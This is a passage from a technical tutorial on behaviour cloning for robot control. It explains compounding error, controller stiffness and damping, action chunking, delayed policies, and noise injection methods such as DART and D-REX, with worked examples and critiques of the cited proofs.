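| the recordings miss some directions in which the state can deviate | the expert's states vary in every direction |
| the clone acts on the current state alone | the clone uses the time or its memory |
| the clone is deterministic, or adds the same noise in every state | its randomness depends on the state |
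| the clone's action changes smoothly with the state | it switches abruptly between different responses |

A system with one coordinate shows how the last three exceptions work. Suppose the next value of x is either 1.2x + u or −1.2x + u, where u is the action and the sign is unknown. Near zero, a smooth deterministic policy behaves like u = kx, which makes x grow for at least one of the signs. A policy that alternates between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x brings x to zero within two steps, though x first grows 2.4-fold if the policy starts with the wrong one. A policy with memory can try any action, see how x changes and work out the sign.

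A policy can also toss a coin between the two actions at each step, which makes large failures rare but still possible. It misses the right action in all of the first ten steps in only 1 run in 1,024, but in that run x grows more than 6,000-fold. An abrupt policy alternates according to the size of x, playing +1.2x in some bands of distance from zero and −1.2x in the bands between them.

These policies were constructed for the proof, and a trained network may not resemble any of them, so Simchowitz and colleagues also trained several kinds of clone on their hard example. With squared error, the clone's deviations grew during training while its validation loss fell. A diffusion policy, a relative of flow matching, did better, and one that predicted several actions at a time did better still. Random actions beat every learned policy, because the system settles on its own when the policy does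 not react to it.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable in open loop, every method that learns only from the expert's recordings can suffer a loss of order 2^H × eₙ, up to a ceiling of order 1, whatever policy it returns. The proof requires the number of state coordinates to grow at least in proportion to log H. With a single coordinate, trying both signs would still work.

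More varied demonstrations help, even in unstable systems. If the expert keeps the system stable and the states it visits are spread smoothly in every direction after the first step, the loss of plain cloning grows only polynomially with the horizon H. Few experts produce such varied demonstrations unprompted. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that adding noise to the expert's actions can provide enough variety.

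The mechanism also occurs outside artificial examples. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) studies a standard model of charged particles moving in their own electric field. A clone with an arbitrarily small loss can add a slight bias to a wave pattern absent from the expert's recordings, and the disturbance then grows exponentially. DAgger-style imitation keeps the growth polynomial.

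### Stiffness and damping

Most robot policies do not set motor forces directly. They output a target position for each joint, and a low-level controller converts the target into a turning force, or torque. The usual kind, a PD (proportional-derivative) controller, works like a spring combined with a shock absorber:

torque = K_p × (target − position) − K_d × velocity + a correction for gravity.

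The two constants are called *gains*. K_p sets the stiffness of the spring and K_d sets the damping. An error in the clone's target adds a force on the joint equal to K_p times the error, so the same error produces a larger force when the controller is stiffer. Damping absorbs the resulting motion.

In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) tested how much this matters for cloning. They recorded demonstrations in simulation as torques, then calculated the position targets that would reproduce the same movements under each pair of gains. The clones therefore learned from almost identical movements and differed only in their targets and controllers. On all six tasks, clones did best with low stiffness and high damping, even though their validation loss was higher. At low stiffness, the target must be farther away to produce the same force, and such targets were harder for the networks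 to predict.

To separate the controller's effect from the policy's, Bronars and colleagues also replayed fixed sequences of actions with random errors added. Soft, well-damped controllers kept a high success rate, while stiff ones failed completely. The advantage also held on a real robot arm, where people gave 100 new demonstrations for each of four settings. Soft controllers go against common practice, since the robot datasets that Bronars and colleagues examined mostly show the close tracking typical of stiff ones. In a study with 12 operators, soft, well-damped settings worked about as well as the others for giving demonstrations once each operator had adjusted how strongly the robot responded to the input device.

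An analysis from April 2026, Seo's *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, explains these results mathematically. For a single joint whose target receives random errors of strength σ², the variance of the position error settles at

σ²K_p / (2K_d).

Doubling the stiffness doubles the variance, and doubling the damping halves it. For a robot with m joints, Seo bounds the chance that the joints stray further than r from the expert's path at some point in H steps by

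2m(H + 1) exp(−r² / (2mΓL_v)).

Here L_v is the validation loss plus an allowance for how far it may underestimate the error in use, and Γ measures how strongly the controller amplifies action errors. The bound depends on their product, so a clone with a higher loss can be safer if its controller amplifies errors less.

Seo checked the prediction by training clones to move a can in simulation, three for each pair of gains:

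| Controller | Validation loss | Average peak deviation | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, well damped | 0.679 | 2.75 | 0% |
| Stiff, well damped | 0.382 | 3.12 | 1.3% |
| Soft, weakly damped | 0.714 | 3.98 | 21.3% |
| Stiff, weakly damped | 0.270 | 6.00 | 89.3% |

The clone with the lowest loss failed most often, where failure means that the joints strayed more than 4.6 from the expert's path, not that the robot dropped the can. The failure rates exaggerate the difference because this threshold lies between the two largest average deviations. The peak deviations differ by a factor of about two.

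Seo's theory assumes that the clone's errors are independent and average zero, and it approximates the robot's motion with linear equations. Under these assumptions, the deviation levels off if the controller is stable. The clone in the lane violates the assumptions about errors, because its error is always 0.6x in the same direction, so each error increases the deviation that causes the next. The theory describes how a controller filters errors, but not how a clone's reaction to its own errors can make them grow. Seo recognises that independence becomes less plausible as covariate shift builds up, and suggests using a larger estimate of the errors then.

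### Executing several actions without looking

A policy that uses *action chunking* predicts the next k actions from one observation and executes all or several of them before taking another observation. If it executes ten actions at 20 steps per second, the robot acts on old information for up to half a second. Almost every leading robot policy does this, although control engineers normally advise against it.

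Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to stability. A robot arm with a position controller is roughly stable in open loop, because the controller pulls the joints towards their targets wherever they start. The clone's reactions can destabilise the arm, and it reacts less often when it observes the state less often.

Suppose the true system is next x = 0.9x + u, so deviations shrink when u = 0. The clone has learned actions that suit a different system, next x = −0.9x + u, and applies u = 0.3x. This would reduce x to −0.6x in that system, but in the true one it gives 1.2x, and after 50 steps the deviation is about 9,100 times its initial size.

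The same clone, with no better model of the system, can instead plan ten actions at a time. From one observation of x, it predicts the states x, −0.6x, 0.36x and so on, and its action at each step is 0.3 times the predicted state. The predicted states shrink, so the actions soon fall almost to zero and the true system settles by itself. The deviation is 42% of its initial value after ten steps and about 1% after five such chunks.

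The theorem covers systems that are stable in open loop. It requires that the clone would be stable in the system it implicitly predicts, but this system need not resemble the true one. If the chunks are long enough, the squared deviation over a whole run is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's runs, and the constant does not depend on H. The necessary length is of order

log c / log(1/ρ),

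where c is a polynomial in C and the steepness of the policy. Because of the logarithm, fairly short chunks are enough. The clone has to execute them, though. If it predicts ten actions, executes one and looks again, x still grows by 20% a step.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool Hang, a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. The expert was a trained network that saw the full state and always took the same action in a given state, so the recordings contained no human pauses, hidden information or disagreement between demonstrators. Executing longer chunks still raised the success rate sharply, and the number of actions executed mattered more than the number predicted. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable in open loop, chunking made the clone much worse. The stability explanation predicts this reversal, although the two tasks also differ in other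 ways.

### Acting on delayed observations

Chunking can also help in other ways when the demonstrators are human. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (August 2026), Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues tested three common explanations: that chunks keep successive actions consistent, that they reduce the number of decisions in a run, and that predicting several actions teaches the network better internal features.

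Their main tool was a *delayed policy*, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. It does not commit to a sequence of actions, and it makes as many decisions as an ordinary clone. If it does as well as chunking, neither consistency nor fewer decisions can be essential to chunking's success.

The tests used Libero-90 (90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each), the smaller Libero-10, and four robomimic tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent. For robomimic, the chunked and delayed columns show the success rates at the best chunk length and the best delay.

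| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunked | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Square nut | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, the delayed policy did better than chunking. A version of the large model π0.5 fine-tuned on Libero did equally well with a delay or with chunking. On the robomimic tasks, a fixed delay helped but did worse than chunking, by almost 24 percentage points on Tool Hang.

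Delays help partly because human demonstrators pause. In one Libero task, which requires the robot to grasp a drawer handle and pull, the demonstrators stopped at the handle for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip. The image hardly changes during the pause, so a clone given only the current image has no information about how long it has been waiting, and it moves or waits at random. A policy that acts on an older image can still use the arm's approach to time the pull. Across Libero-90, the demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier. But chunking did not reliably help most on the tasks where this effect was strongest, so pauses are only part of the explanation.

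Delays also reduce compounding error, because an earlier state has had less time to drift away from the recordings. Lazzati and colleagues show that, in systems where a change in the state or action causes at most an equally large change in the next state, a one-step clone with a small error ε can lose reward of order 2^H ε. As with the car in the lane, this proves that a bad clone exists, not that training would find it. If a policy predicts the demonstrator's actions accurately over the next k steps, the bound becomes

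(k + 1)^(H/k) ε,

whether it executes them as a chunk or acts with a delay of k steps. At H = 100 and k = 10, the factor falls from about 10³⁰ to about 3 × 10¹⁰. That is still useless as a guarantee, but the improvement is the same for both kinds of policy.

To explain why a fixed delay falls short on some tasks, Lazzati and colleagues compare a chunked policy to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. A policy trained with chunks of 20 learns to predict each action from 20 different observations, but a fixed delay uses only one of these predictions. They therefore drew a new delay at random at every step for the same trained policy. This came within about three points of chunking on every task in the table and beat it on Libero-90.

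The evidence for the ensemble explanation is mixed. Combining several separately trained policies raised success from 12.6% to 41.5% on Transport and from 75.2% to 87.6% on Tool Hang. But averaging one chunked policy's predictions across different delays, which is closer to what an ensemble normally does, reached only 42.2% on Tool Hang, worse than a single fixed delay and far below the 71.8% for random delays. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that the randomness matters, but the ensemble analogy alone does not explain why.

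They repeated the comparison on a real robot arm that put a carrot in a bowl, took bread out of a toaster and put sushi in a cup. Each policy learned from 50 demonstrations and made 50 attempts per task. Chunking did much better than choosing one action at a time. A fixed delay recovered much of the gain but generally not all of it, while random delays matched or exceeded chunking.

In both accounts, chunking reduces compounding error by keeping the clone from reacting immediately to its own latest deviation. But Zhang and colleagues call executing chunks in open loop the key, whereas Lazzati and colleagues get similar results from policies that choose an action at every step. The mirror-image example suggests how both can be right. With a delay of ten steps, that clone's action would be almost zero, because the state it predicts has nearly vanished by then, and x would shrink by nearly 10%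 a step. Zhang and colleagues prove that chunking is sufficient under their assumptions, not that it is necessary, and they expressly leave room for other benefits.

The experiments also cover different conditions. Lazzati's robots all had low-level controllers that track commanded movements, the setting where Zhang and colleagues expect open-loop stability. HalfCheetah would be a more revealing test for delayed policies, since it needs prompt correction and stale information should hurt. Delayed policies matched chunking in Lazzati's main experiments, which ran at 15 to 20 steps per second, but not at 50 to 60. Treating each group of five actions as a single action improved the delayed policies considerably, perhaps because people update their movements only a few times a second and the actions in between belong together.

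To measure whether a particular robot is stable enough for action chunking, *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) proposes disturbing a run at a chosen state, replaying the remaining actions unchanged and estimating how fast the deviation grows or shrinks. Repeating this at many states can show where in a task the robot can safely act without new observations. Checking stability when the cloned policy controls the robot is harder because it requires a trained policy.

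## Adding noise while the demonstrator acts

The exponential growth of error that Simchowitz and colleagues proved depends on recordings in which the expert hardly ever leaves its path. Pomerleau added examples of recovery by shifting ALVINN's camera images, and DAgger adds them by having the expert label the states the learner reaches. A simpler method, *noise injection*, pushes the robot off course while the demonstrator is controlling it and records how the demonstrator brings it back.

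### Recording the intended action

Each step of a disturbed demonstration works as follows:

1. The demonstrator observes the state s and chooses an action a.
2. The program stores the pair (s, a).
3. The program draws a random disturbance z and sends a + z to the robot.
4. The robot ends up slightly away from where the demonstrator was steering it, and the demonstrator responds to this new state at the next step.

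Behaviour cloning then trains as usual on the stored pairs, in which the label is the intended action a, not the disturbed action a + z. Suppose a driver in the middle of the lane holds the wheel straight and the disturbance turns it left. The stored pair teaches the clone to drive straight in the middle of the lane. A moment later the car is too far left and the driver steers right, which gives the clone an example of recovery. Storing the disturbed action would instead teach the clone to turn left from the middle of the lane. Such errors average out if the disturbances favour no direction, but only with many more recordings.

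A driver's own slips also lead to recoveries, but the slips are recorded as if the driver had meant them. The program generates the deliberate noise, so it can leave that noise out of the label.

The car in the lane, with next x = 1.2x + u, shows the effect of this noise. The clone that drifts out of the lane had a total squared error of only 0.00005 on the expert's run. If a random disturbance of up to ten centimetres either way is added to each of the expert's actions, the car keeps leaving the middle and the expert keeps correcting. Over 50 steps, the same clone's total squared error is then about 0.08, some 1,600 times as large, so training would no longer settle on that clone.

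Noise also makes it possible to tell apart the two systems that produce identical recordings when x starts at zero. If a disturbance pushes x to 0.1, the expert in System A adds −0.14 to its action and the expert in System B adds 0.09. The recordings now contain the information about a that was missing before.

### Fitting the noise to the clone's errors

In *DART* (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) proposed sizing the disturbances to resemble the clone's future errors, so that the demonstrations cover the states the clone will reach.

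When an action has several parts, such as the torques at six joints, the noise has a shape as well as a size. A covariance matrix Σ describes both. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the noise in each part, and the other entries show how the parts vary together. The sum of the diagonal entries, called the trace, is the average squared size of the noise. DART estimates the matrix from the differences between the clone's actions and the demonstrator's:

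Σ̂ = average of (π̂(s) − π_D(s))(π̂(s) − π_D(s))ᵀ.

If the clone's steering is often wrong but its braking is nearly right, the noise will mostly disturb the steering. For discrete actions, the noise is a random action taken with some probability, and the best-fitting probability is the clone's imitation error ε.

The final clone's errors are unknown until the data exist, so DART works in rounds:

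1. The demonstrator records some runs with the current noise.
2. Behaviour cloning trains a policy on all the runs so far.
3. The program calculates Σ̂ from this policy's errors, preferably on runs it did not train on.
4. The program rescales the noise to Σ = αΣ̂ / (H × trace of Σ̂), where α is a guess at the final clone's total squared error over a run.
5. The next round uses the new noise.

The rescaling allows for covariate shift, since noise fitted to the clone's errors in the demonstrator's states may be too weak.

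Laskey and colleagues also prove that adding Gaussian noise reduces an upper bound on the covariate shift from infinity to a finite value. This is weak support for the method, because the result holds only if the clone's own actions have some randomness, and a finite bound can still be too large to rule anything out.

### DART's results

Laskey and colleagues first tested DART on four simulated robots: Walker, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The demonstrators were trained networks. DART matched DAgger on all four, while plain cloning did worse on Walker and Humanoid. On Humanoid, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time because DAgger retrained its policy after every demonstration. When DAgger retrained only as often as DART, it performed much worse on Humanoid.

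DART also reduced performance less during data collection. On Humanoid, the demonstrator earned only 5% less reward than usual when noise was added to its actions, whereas the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less. On a physical robot, a drop that large could mean many falls.

The evidence that the noise needs a fitted shape is much weaker. Laskey and colleagues compared DART with *isotropic* noise, which is equally strong in every part of the action, and found that the isotropic noise performed badly. But they gave it a variance of 1 in each part without tuning, so its average squared size was 3 on Hopper and 17 on Humanoid. In a further experiment, they chose the shape of the noise at random and set its size separately. With an average squared size of 0.5, this noise did as well as DART on all four robots. Much smaller or larger noise could cause far higher losses. Size therefore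 seems to have mattered more than shape, and DART's main practical benefit may be that it finds a reasonable size without trial and error.

In the second test, four people taught a Toyota robot to push groceries aside in a cupboard until it had a clear path to a mustard bottle. Each person gave 10 undisturbed demonstrations, then 30 more for each of three methods, in varying order. The robot succeeded 49% of the time with plain cloning, 79% with noise at three times the variance of the first clone's errors, and 72% with noise at six times. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the demonstrators, but with only four people, the seven-point difference could easily be chance. The gain over plain cloning is much larger, and all three methods used the same amount of data.

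### A guarantee for noise of fixed size

Noise injection worked in practice before anyone had a satisfactory guarantee for it. Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2023), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, proved that the loss is at most of order

H²d/σ,

where d is the average distance between the clone's action and the expert's, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and H is an effective horizon, since their setting gives later rewards less weight. The result needs no assumption about the system's stability. However, it compares a disturbed clone with a disturbed expert, so it doesn't cover a clone that runs without noise, and the disturbed expert may itself be poor. Maran and colleagues checked this second concern with three training methods on three simulated tasks. In at least seven of the nine cases, noise caused no significant drop in the expert's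 return.

Zhang and colleagues, who proved that action chunking limits compounding error in stable systems, have a second theorem for systems that may be unstable without control. It compares the clone with the expert when both run undisturbed. The theorem assumes that:

- half the recorded trajectories are clean, and half come from an expert whose actions receive random disturbances of size at most σ;
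- every label is the intended action;
- the expert keeps the system stable;
- the system, the expert and the clone all respond smoothly to changes in the state.

Let ℓ be the clone's expected squared error, added up over a run from this mixture. Start the clone and the expert in the same state, and add up the squared distances between their states and actions, counting at most 1 per step. This total is at most

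cHℓ/σ²,

where c depends on how stable and smooth the system and the policies are, but not on H. The exponential factor is gone. Under a further mild condition on how the clone's errors are distributed, the bound becomes

cℓ₀ + cHℓ²/σ⁴,

where ℓ₀ is the squared error on clean runs alone. Since ℓ² shrinks faster than ℓ, the term containing H becomes negligible once there are enough recordings.

### Why the noise needs no fitting

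A clone that starts on the expert's path leaves it only through its own wrong actions. Noise added to the expert's actions pushes the state in the same directions, and pushes it furthest where errors would grow most. For example, if a steering error moves a car ten times as far as an equal braking error, equal noise on both spreads the recordings ten times as widely in the direction that steering controls. In directions where noise hardly moves the state, the clone's errors hardly move it either, so having few examples there does little harm.

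This is also why the theorem does not require querying the expert repeatedly. A clone that follows the expert closely enough stays near the expert's path, so it only needs to learn how the expert recovers from nearby states. Noise of fixed size covers those states whatever mistakes the clone makes, so one round of recording is enough. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much additional rounds could help in practice.

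The clean half of the data matters too, because disturbed runs can miss the expert's own path. If the expert cancels any deviation in a single step, the next deviation in a disturbed run is just the latest disturbance. When the action has many components, random disturbances nearly all have about the same overall size, so the recorded states surround the expert's path but almost never come close to it. A clone could match every disturbed recording and still act wrongly on the path. Zhang and colleagues prove that disturbed runs alone, however many there are, can leave an error of order σ⁴, while a single clean run would reveal the fault.

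Their bound for disturbed data alone is of order ℓ/σ² + σ², ignoring the horizon and other constants. With ℓ = 0.0001, the bound is smallest at σ = 0.1, where it equals 0.02. The mixture removes the second term, so σ can be as large as smoothness allows. At σ = 0.5, the remaining term is 0.0004.

### HalfCheetah and Humanoid

Zhang and colleagues compared this recipe with DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, using 300-step runs and trained networks as experts. All methods received the same number of trajectories. DAgger and DART collected theirs in five rounds, while plain noise injection collected all of its trajectories at once, half of them without noise. The researchers trained five clones for each setting and tested each on 100 runs.

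Zhang and colleagues tried noise sizes of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on HalfCheetah. Sufficiently large noise greatly improved the clone, which then matched DAgger and DART. On Humanoid, with sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25, plain noise was reliable, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute DAgger's worse results to poor runs by the learned policy, and DART's to overly aggressive shaping of the noise.

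A large difference in the amount of noise may explain why these results seem to contradict the failure of isotropic noise in Laskey's experiments. On HalfCheetah, Laskey's untuned noise had an average squared size of 6, compared with 1 for the strongest noise that Zhang and colleagues used.

A separate test on HalfCheetah confirmed that the choice of label matters. At size 1, the noise changes each of the six parts of the action by about 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. Clones trained on the disturbed actions failed badly, while clones trained on the intended actions improved. With noise of size 0.5, changing the share of clean trajectories made little difference once there were enough disturbed ones, although the theory might suggest a larger effect.

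Noise can also be combined with action chunking. On Tool Hang, Zhang and colleagues added small noise, of size 0.05, to half of the training runs, and this raised success. Long chunks reduce the benefit, because the clone has to predict the expert's responses to disturbances that have not happened yet.

### How much noise a demonstration can bear

Very weak noise barely moves the robot, so the recordings contain almost no recoveries. The factor 1/σ² in the theorem reflects this. Strong noise can ruin the demonstration. A Humanoid run ends when the robot falls, so Zhang and colleagues set the upper limit on noise at the level where the recordings still contained 80% of the possible steps. A fall in a simulator only loses data, but a real robot might break something. Zhang and colleagues also caution that equal noise in every direction may be unsuitable for robots doing very delicate work.

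One way to avoid the risk is to disturb the recordings afterwards. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) shifts recorded states by a calibrated amount and calculates a smooth series of actions leading back to the original trajectory. This calculation is easy when the actions are joint positions, much as geometry made it easy for ALVINN. The calibrated noise did as well as the best of several noise levels tried. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) instead learns from the demonstrations which observations and actions go together, and generates new observation-action pairs.

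The noise may also change how a human demonstrator behaves. DART's theory assumes that the demonstrator acts as usual despite the disturbances, but a person whose robot keeps twitching may become hesitant or overcorrect.

A demonstrator who is bad at recovering is a more serious problem. Suppose the driver in the lane overcorrects with u = −2.3x. The next x is then −1.1x, so the car swings from side to side and each swing is 10% wider than the last. A clean recording that starts in the middle of the lane would never show this habit, but adding noise reveals it, and the clone learns to copy it. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues assumes that the expert keeps the system stable, which excludes such a driver.

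All these methods add noise to improve the clone's training data, and the clone then runs without it. D-REX instead adds noise after cloning, replacing some of the clone's actions with random ones to make its behaviour worse.

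## Adding noise to a cloned policy to produce trajectories of graded quality

If adding more noise to a cloned policy makes it behave worse, a run with little noise is probably better than a run with a lot. This lets us roughly rank the runs without knowing the reward or watching them. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) uses this idea in D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which clones a mediocre demonstrator, runs the clone at several noise levels, and learns a reward function that scores the less noisy runs higher.

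The method relies on the return falling as the noise rises. Brown and colleagues say they prove that it does, but their proof has a gap. Their measurements and later ones still suggest that the return usually falls.

### Replacing some of the clone's actions

The injected noise level, η, is the chance per step that a random action replaces the clone's. Each step works as follows:

1. The clone receives the current state and chooses an action.
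2. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If the number is below η, the program discards the clone's action and draws one at random from all possible actions.
4. The program carries out the action, and the clone responds to the new state at the next step.

In an Atari game, the random draw can pick the clone's own choice. With |A| possible actions, the clone's choice therefore has a probability of 1 − η + η/|A|, and every other action has a probability of η/|A|. With four actions and η = 0.5, these probabilities are 62.5% and 12.5%.

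For a simulated robot with continuous actions, the program draws each component of the action independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. A robot with six joints therefore receives six random commands for that step. This is much rougher than DART's noise, which shifts the demonstrator's action rather than replacing it.

Brown and colleagues generated 100 noisy runs for each task. For the robots, they used 20 evenly spaced noise levels (η) from 0 to 0.95, with five runs at each. For Atari, they used η = 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with 20 runs at each (one appendix gives the lowest level as 0.01). D-REX treats runs at the same level as equally good and ranks every other pair by noise level. Ten recordings of an Atari game yield 4,000 ranked pairs, and a single robot demonstration of 1,000 steps yields 4,750. Generating the runs requires the environment or a simulator, but not the reward.

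### The chance of a wrong action

Suppose that every state has exactly one best action, and that the clone picks it with probability β. The noisy clone can then go wrong in two ways. With probability 1 − η the clone keeps control, and it errs with probability 1 − β. With probability η the random draw decides, and it misses the best action with probability (|A| − 1)/|A|. Adding the two gives the chance of a suboptimal action:

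p = (1 − β)(1 − η) + η(|A| − 1)/|A|.

The error rate p changes linearly with η, from 1 − β, the clone's own error rate, at η = 0 to (|A| − 1)/|A|, the error rate of random guessing, at η = 1. The slope is β − 1/|A|, so p rises with η exactly when β > 1/|A|, that is, when the clone is better than random guessing. With four actions and β = 0.7, p is 0.30 without noise, 0.525 at η = 0.5 and 0.75 at η = 1. If β were only 0.1, noise would reduce the error rate from 0.9 to 0.75.

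For large action sets, Brown and colleagues shorten the formula to 1 − β(1 − η). With only four actions this is a poor approximation, giving 0.65 at η = 0.5 instead of 0.525.

β is measured against the best action rather than the demonstrator's, so a clone can have a low imitation error and still have a low β in some states. If the driver cuts every left-hand bend and the clone copies this perfectly, β is zero in those bends, while a random action would sometimes be right.

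### The gap in the proof

Brown and colleagues claim that, with high probability, each increase in noise lowers the expected return. Their appendix first assumes that β is the same in every state and that the states in a run are independent. The number of wrong actions in H steps then has a binomial distribution with mean Hp, where p is the probability of a wrong action at each step. This number stays close to that mean when the run is long.

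With β = 0.7 and four actions, a run of 100 steps averages about 41 wrong actions at η = 0.25 and 52 or 53 at η = 0.5. In about one pair of runs in twenty, the less noisy run has more wrong actions. Over 1,000 steps this practically never happens.

But this argument concerns the number of wrong actions rather than the reward lost, and the effect of one wrong action can range from no loss to the failure of the whole run. It also assumes that states are independent, which excludes covariate shift. Brown and colleagues note that this part of their analysis ignores compounding error.

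They then turn to compounding error with a corollary based on Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound. If C is the total cost of a run, so that lower is better, the corollary states that

C(noisy clone) ≤ C(expert) + H²(1 − β(1 − η)).

The right-hand side grows with η, but it is only an upper limit on the cost, so its growth does not show that the cost itself grows. The limit is also uninformative at these error rates. With H = 100 and β = 0.7, it allows an extra cost of 3,000 even without noise, although a run can lose at most 100. Finally, the corollary assumes that the clone learned from an expert, whereas D-REX is meant for demonstrators who are not experts.

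Let J_k be the average return when random actions replace the clone's at k randomly chosen steps. A different condition, that every increase in k lowers J_k, would be enough to make the expected return fall as η rises. The choice of which steps are random does not depend on the state, so the program can make it before the run starts, and a higher η makes larger values of k more likely. This argument holds however much the errors compound, but the condition depends on the task and the clone, and it fails in some Atari games.

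### Clones that get stuck

In the game Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. When the ball falls past the paddle, the player has to release a new one. The picture stays the same until then, so a clone that always takes the same action in the same state may never release the ball.

Brown and colleagues found that clones often got stuck in this way and that most Atari games needed some noise even at the best level, so their Atari schedule starts at 0.02 instead of zero. In the stuck state β is zero, which is below 1/|A|, so noise helps. If one of four actions releases the ball, a noise level of 0.02 produces that action with probability 0.005 per step, or once in 200 steps on average. The clone can then continue playing, which raises its return.

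The researchers also recorded four runs of 500 steps in which the player did nothing, and ranked them below all the others. Without these runs, the policy trained on the learned reward sometimes stayed at the start screen.

### How compounding error spaces the grades

Even if every increase in noise lowers the return, equal increases may not lower it by equal amounts. Take a perfect clone (β = 1) on a 100-step task with so many actions that a random one is almost always wrong. The table shows the average number of good steps under two extreme assumptions about errors.

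| Noise level (η) | Good steps, errors put right at once | Good steps, errors never put right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98 | 42.5 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 0.3 |

If the clone corrects every error immediately, 100(1 − η) steps are good and the grades are evenly spaced. If errors are permanent, a run is good only until its first random action, and the earlier 100-step calculation with η in place of ε gives the last column. Nearly all the loss then occurs below η = 0.25, so the three noisier levels are almost equally bad.

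Permanent errors also make single runs hard to rank. A run at η = 0.5 lasts longer than a run at η = 0.25 about one time in five, and equally long about as often. When errors are corrected immediately, the noisier run almost never does better. D-REX's ranking method can tolerate some pairs in the wrong order. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), which introduced the method, reports that it tolerated up to around 15% in a test on the simulated robot Hopper.

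More noise levels near zero would help in the permanent case. The robot schedule has levels at 0, 0.05 and 0.1, where the perfect clone would take 100, 19 and 9 good steps. The Atari schedule has no levels between 0.02 and 0.25.

These figures assume that the clone never errs. With a real clone, random actions also cause covariate shift, so β falls as η rises. If β is 0.7 without noise but averages 0.4 at η = 0.5, the chance of a wrong action at that noise level is 0.675, compared with 0.525 if β had stayed at 0.7.

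### Measured curves

To measure how return changes with noise, Brown and colleagues cloned partly trained game-playing and robot-control programs that performed clearly better than random but well below what full training could reach. They ran each clone at increasing noise levels and scored the runs with the true reward, which D-REX is not given.

On Hopper, HalfCheetah and seven Atari games, the average return fell almost steadily as noise increased, until it matched that of a random policy. Brown and colleagues also report that clones with little noise tended to do about as well as the demonstrator. Their results table supports this for Hopper, where the clone averaged 944 and the demonstrator 1,029, but not for HalfCheetah, where the clone averaged −116 and the demonstrator 188. When a clone starts so far below its demonstrator, there is a narrower range of returns between its own and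 a random policy's.

These curves support the assumption better than the proof does, but they are coarse. Each robot average comes from five runs and each Atari average from 20, so a small rise between neighbouring levels could be chance. Brown and colleagues trained the robots' reward function without pairs of runs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which made the training more stable.

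Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, looked at the shape of the curve more closely. They trained programs on five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, using three reinforcement learning algorithms, and added noise as D-REX does. They then fitted a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve with four adjustable numbers:

return at η = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀.

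Here c sets the height of the curve, k its steepness, x₀ the noise level at its middle and y₀ its vertical position. For example, with c = 100, k = −12, x₀ = 0.4 and y₀ = 0, the return is 99 without noise, 86 at η = 0.25, 23 at η = 0.5 and 1.5 at η = 0.75. Such a policy still performs well when random actions are occasional, but its return drops quickly once they become frequent.

The sigmoid fitted very well, with an average R² of 0.996 across all tasks and algorithms, where 1 means the curve passes through every point. The curve that Chen and colleagues attribute to D-REX averaged 0.812, and its fit varied much more from case to case.

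D-REX assumes only an order among the returns, so that comparison does not test its assumption directly. Chen and colleagues derive the even spacing from the ranking loss. They prove that, with three noise levels, the loss is smallest when the middle run's learned return is exactly halfway between the other two, whether the levels are 0, 0.5 and 1 or 0, 0.01 and 1. The low R² is therefore evidence against even spacing, but not against returns falling as noise increases. The fitted sigmoid also falls as noise increases, so its close fit is evidence that the measured returns do too.

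The figure of 0.996 is less impressive for the Atari games, because Chen and colleagues measured only five noise levels, and a curve with four adjustable parameters can pass close to almost any five points that fall steadily. The robot curves, with 20 noise levels, are stronger evidence. But even a good fit to them does not establish an S shape, since a sigmoid can also look almost straight or drop steeply from the start, depending on k and x₀.

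Chen and colleagues also added the noise to fully trained policies, not to clones. During training, such a policy tries many actions and learns to recover from the bad ones. A clone has seen only the demonstrator's states, so its return may fall sooner and more steeply as noise increases. The flat start of an S-shaped curve is therefore the part least likely to appear in clones.

The rule for ending a run also affects the curve. Hopper and Ant normally end a run when the robot falls over, which makes a fall a permanent error. Chen and colleagues switched this rule off when they tested their reward-learning method, which fits the learned reward to the sigmoid. They explain that with the rule on, the return depends almost entirely on how long the run lasts, so even a reward of 1 for every step would look like an excellent reward function.

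### Noise on a real robot

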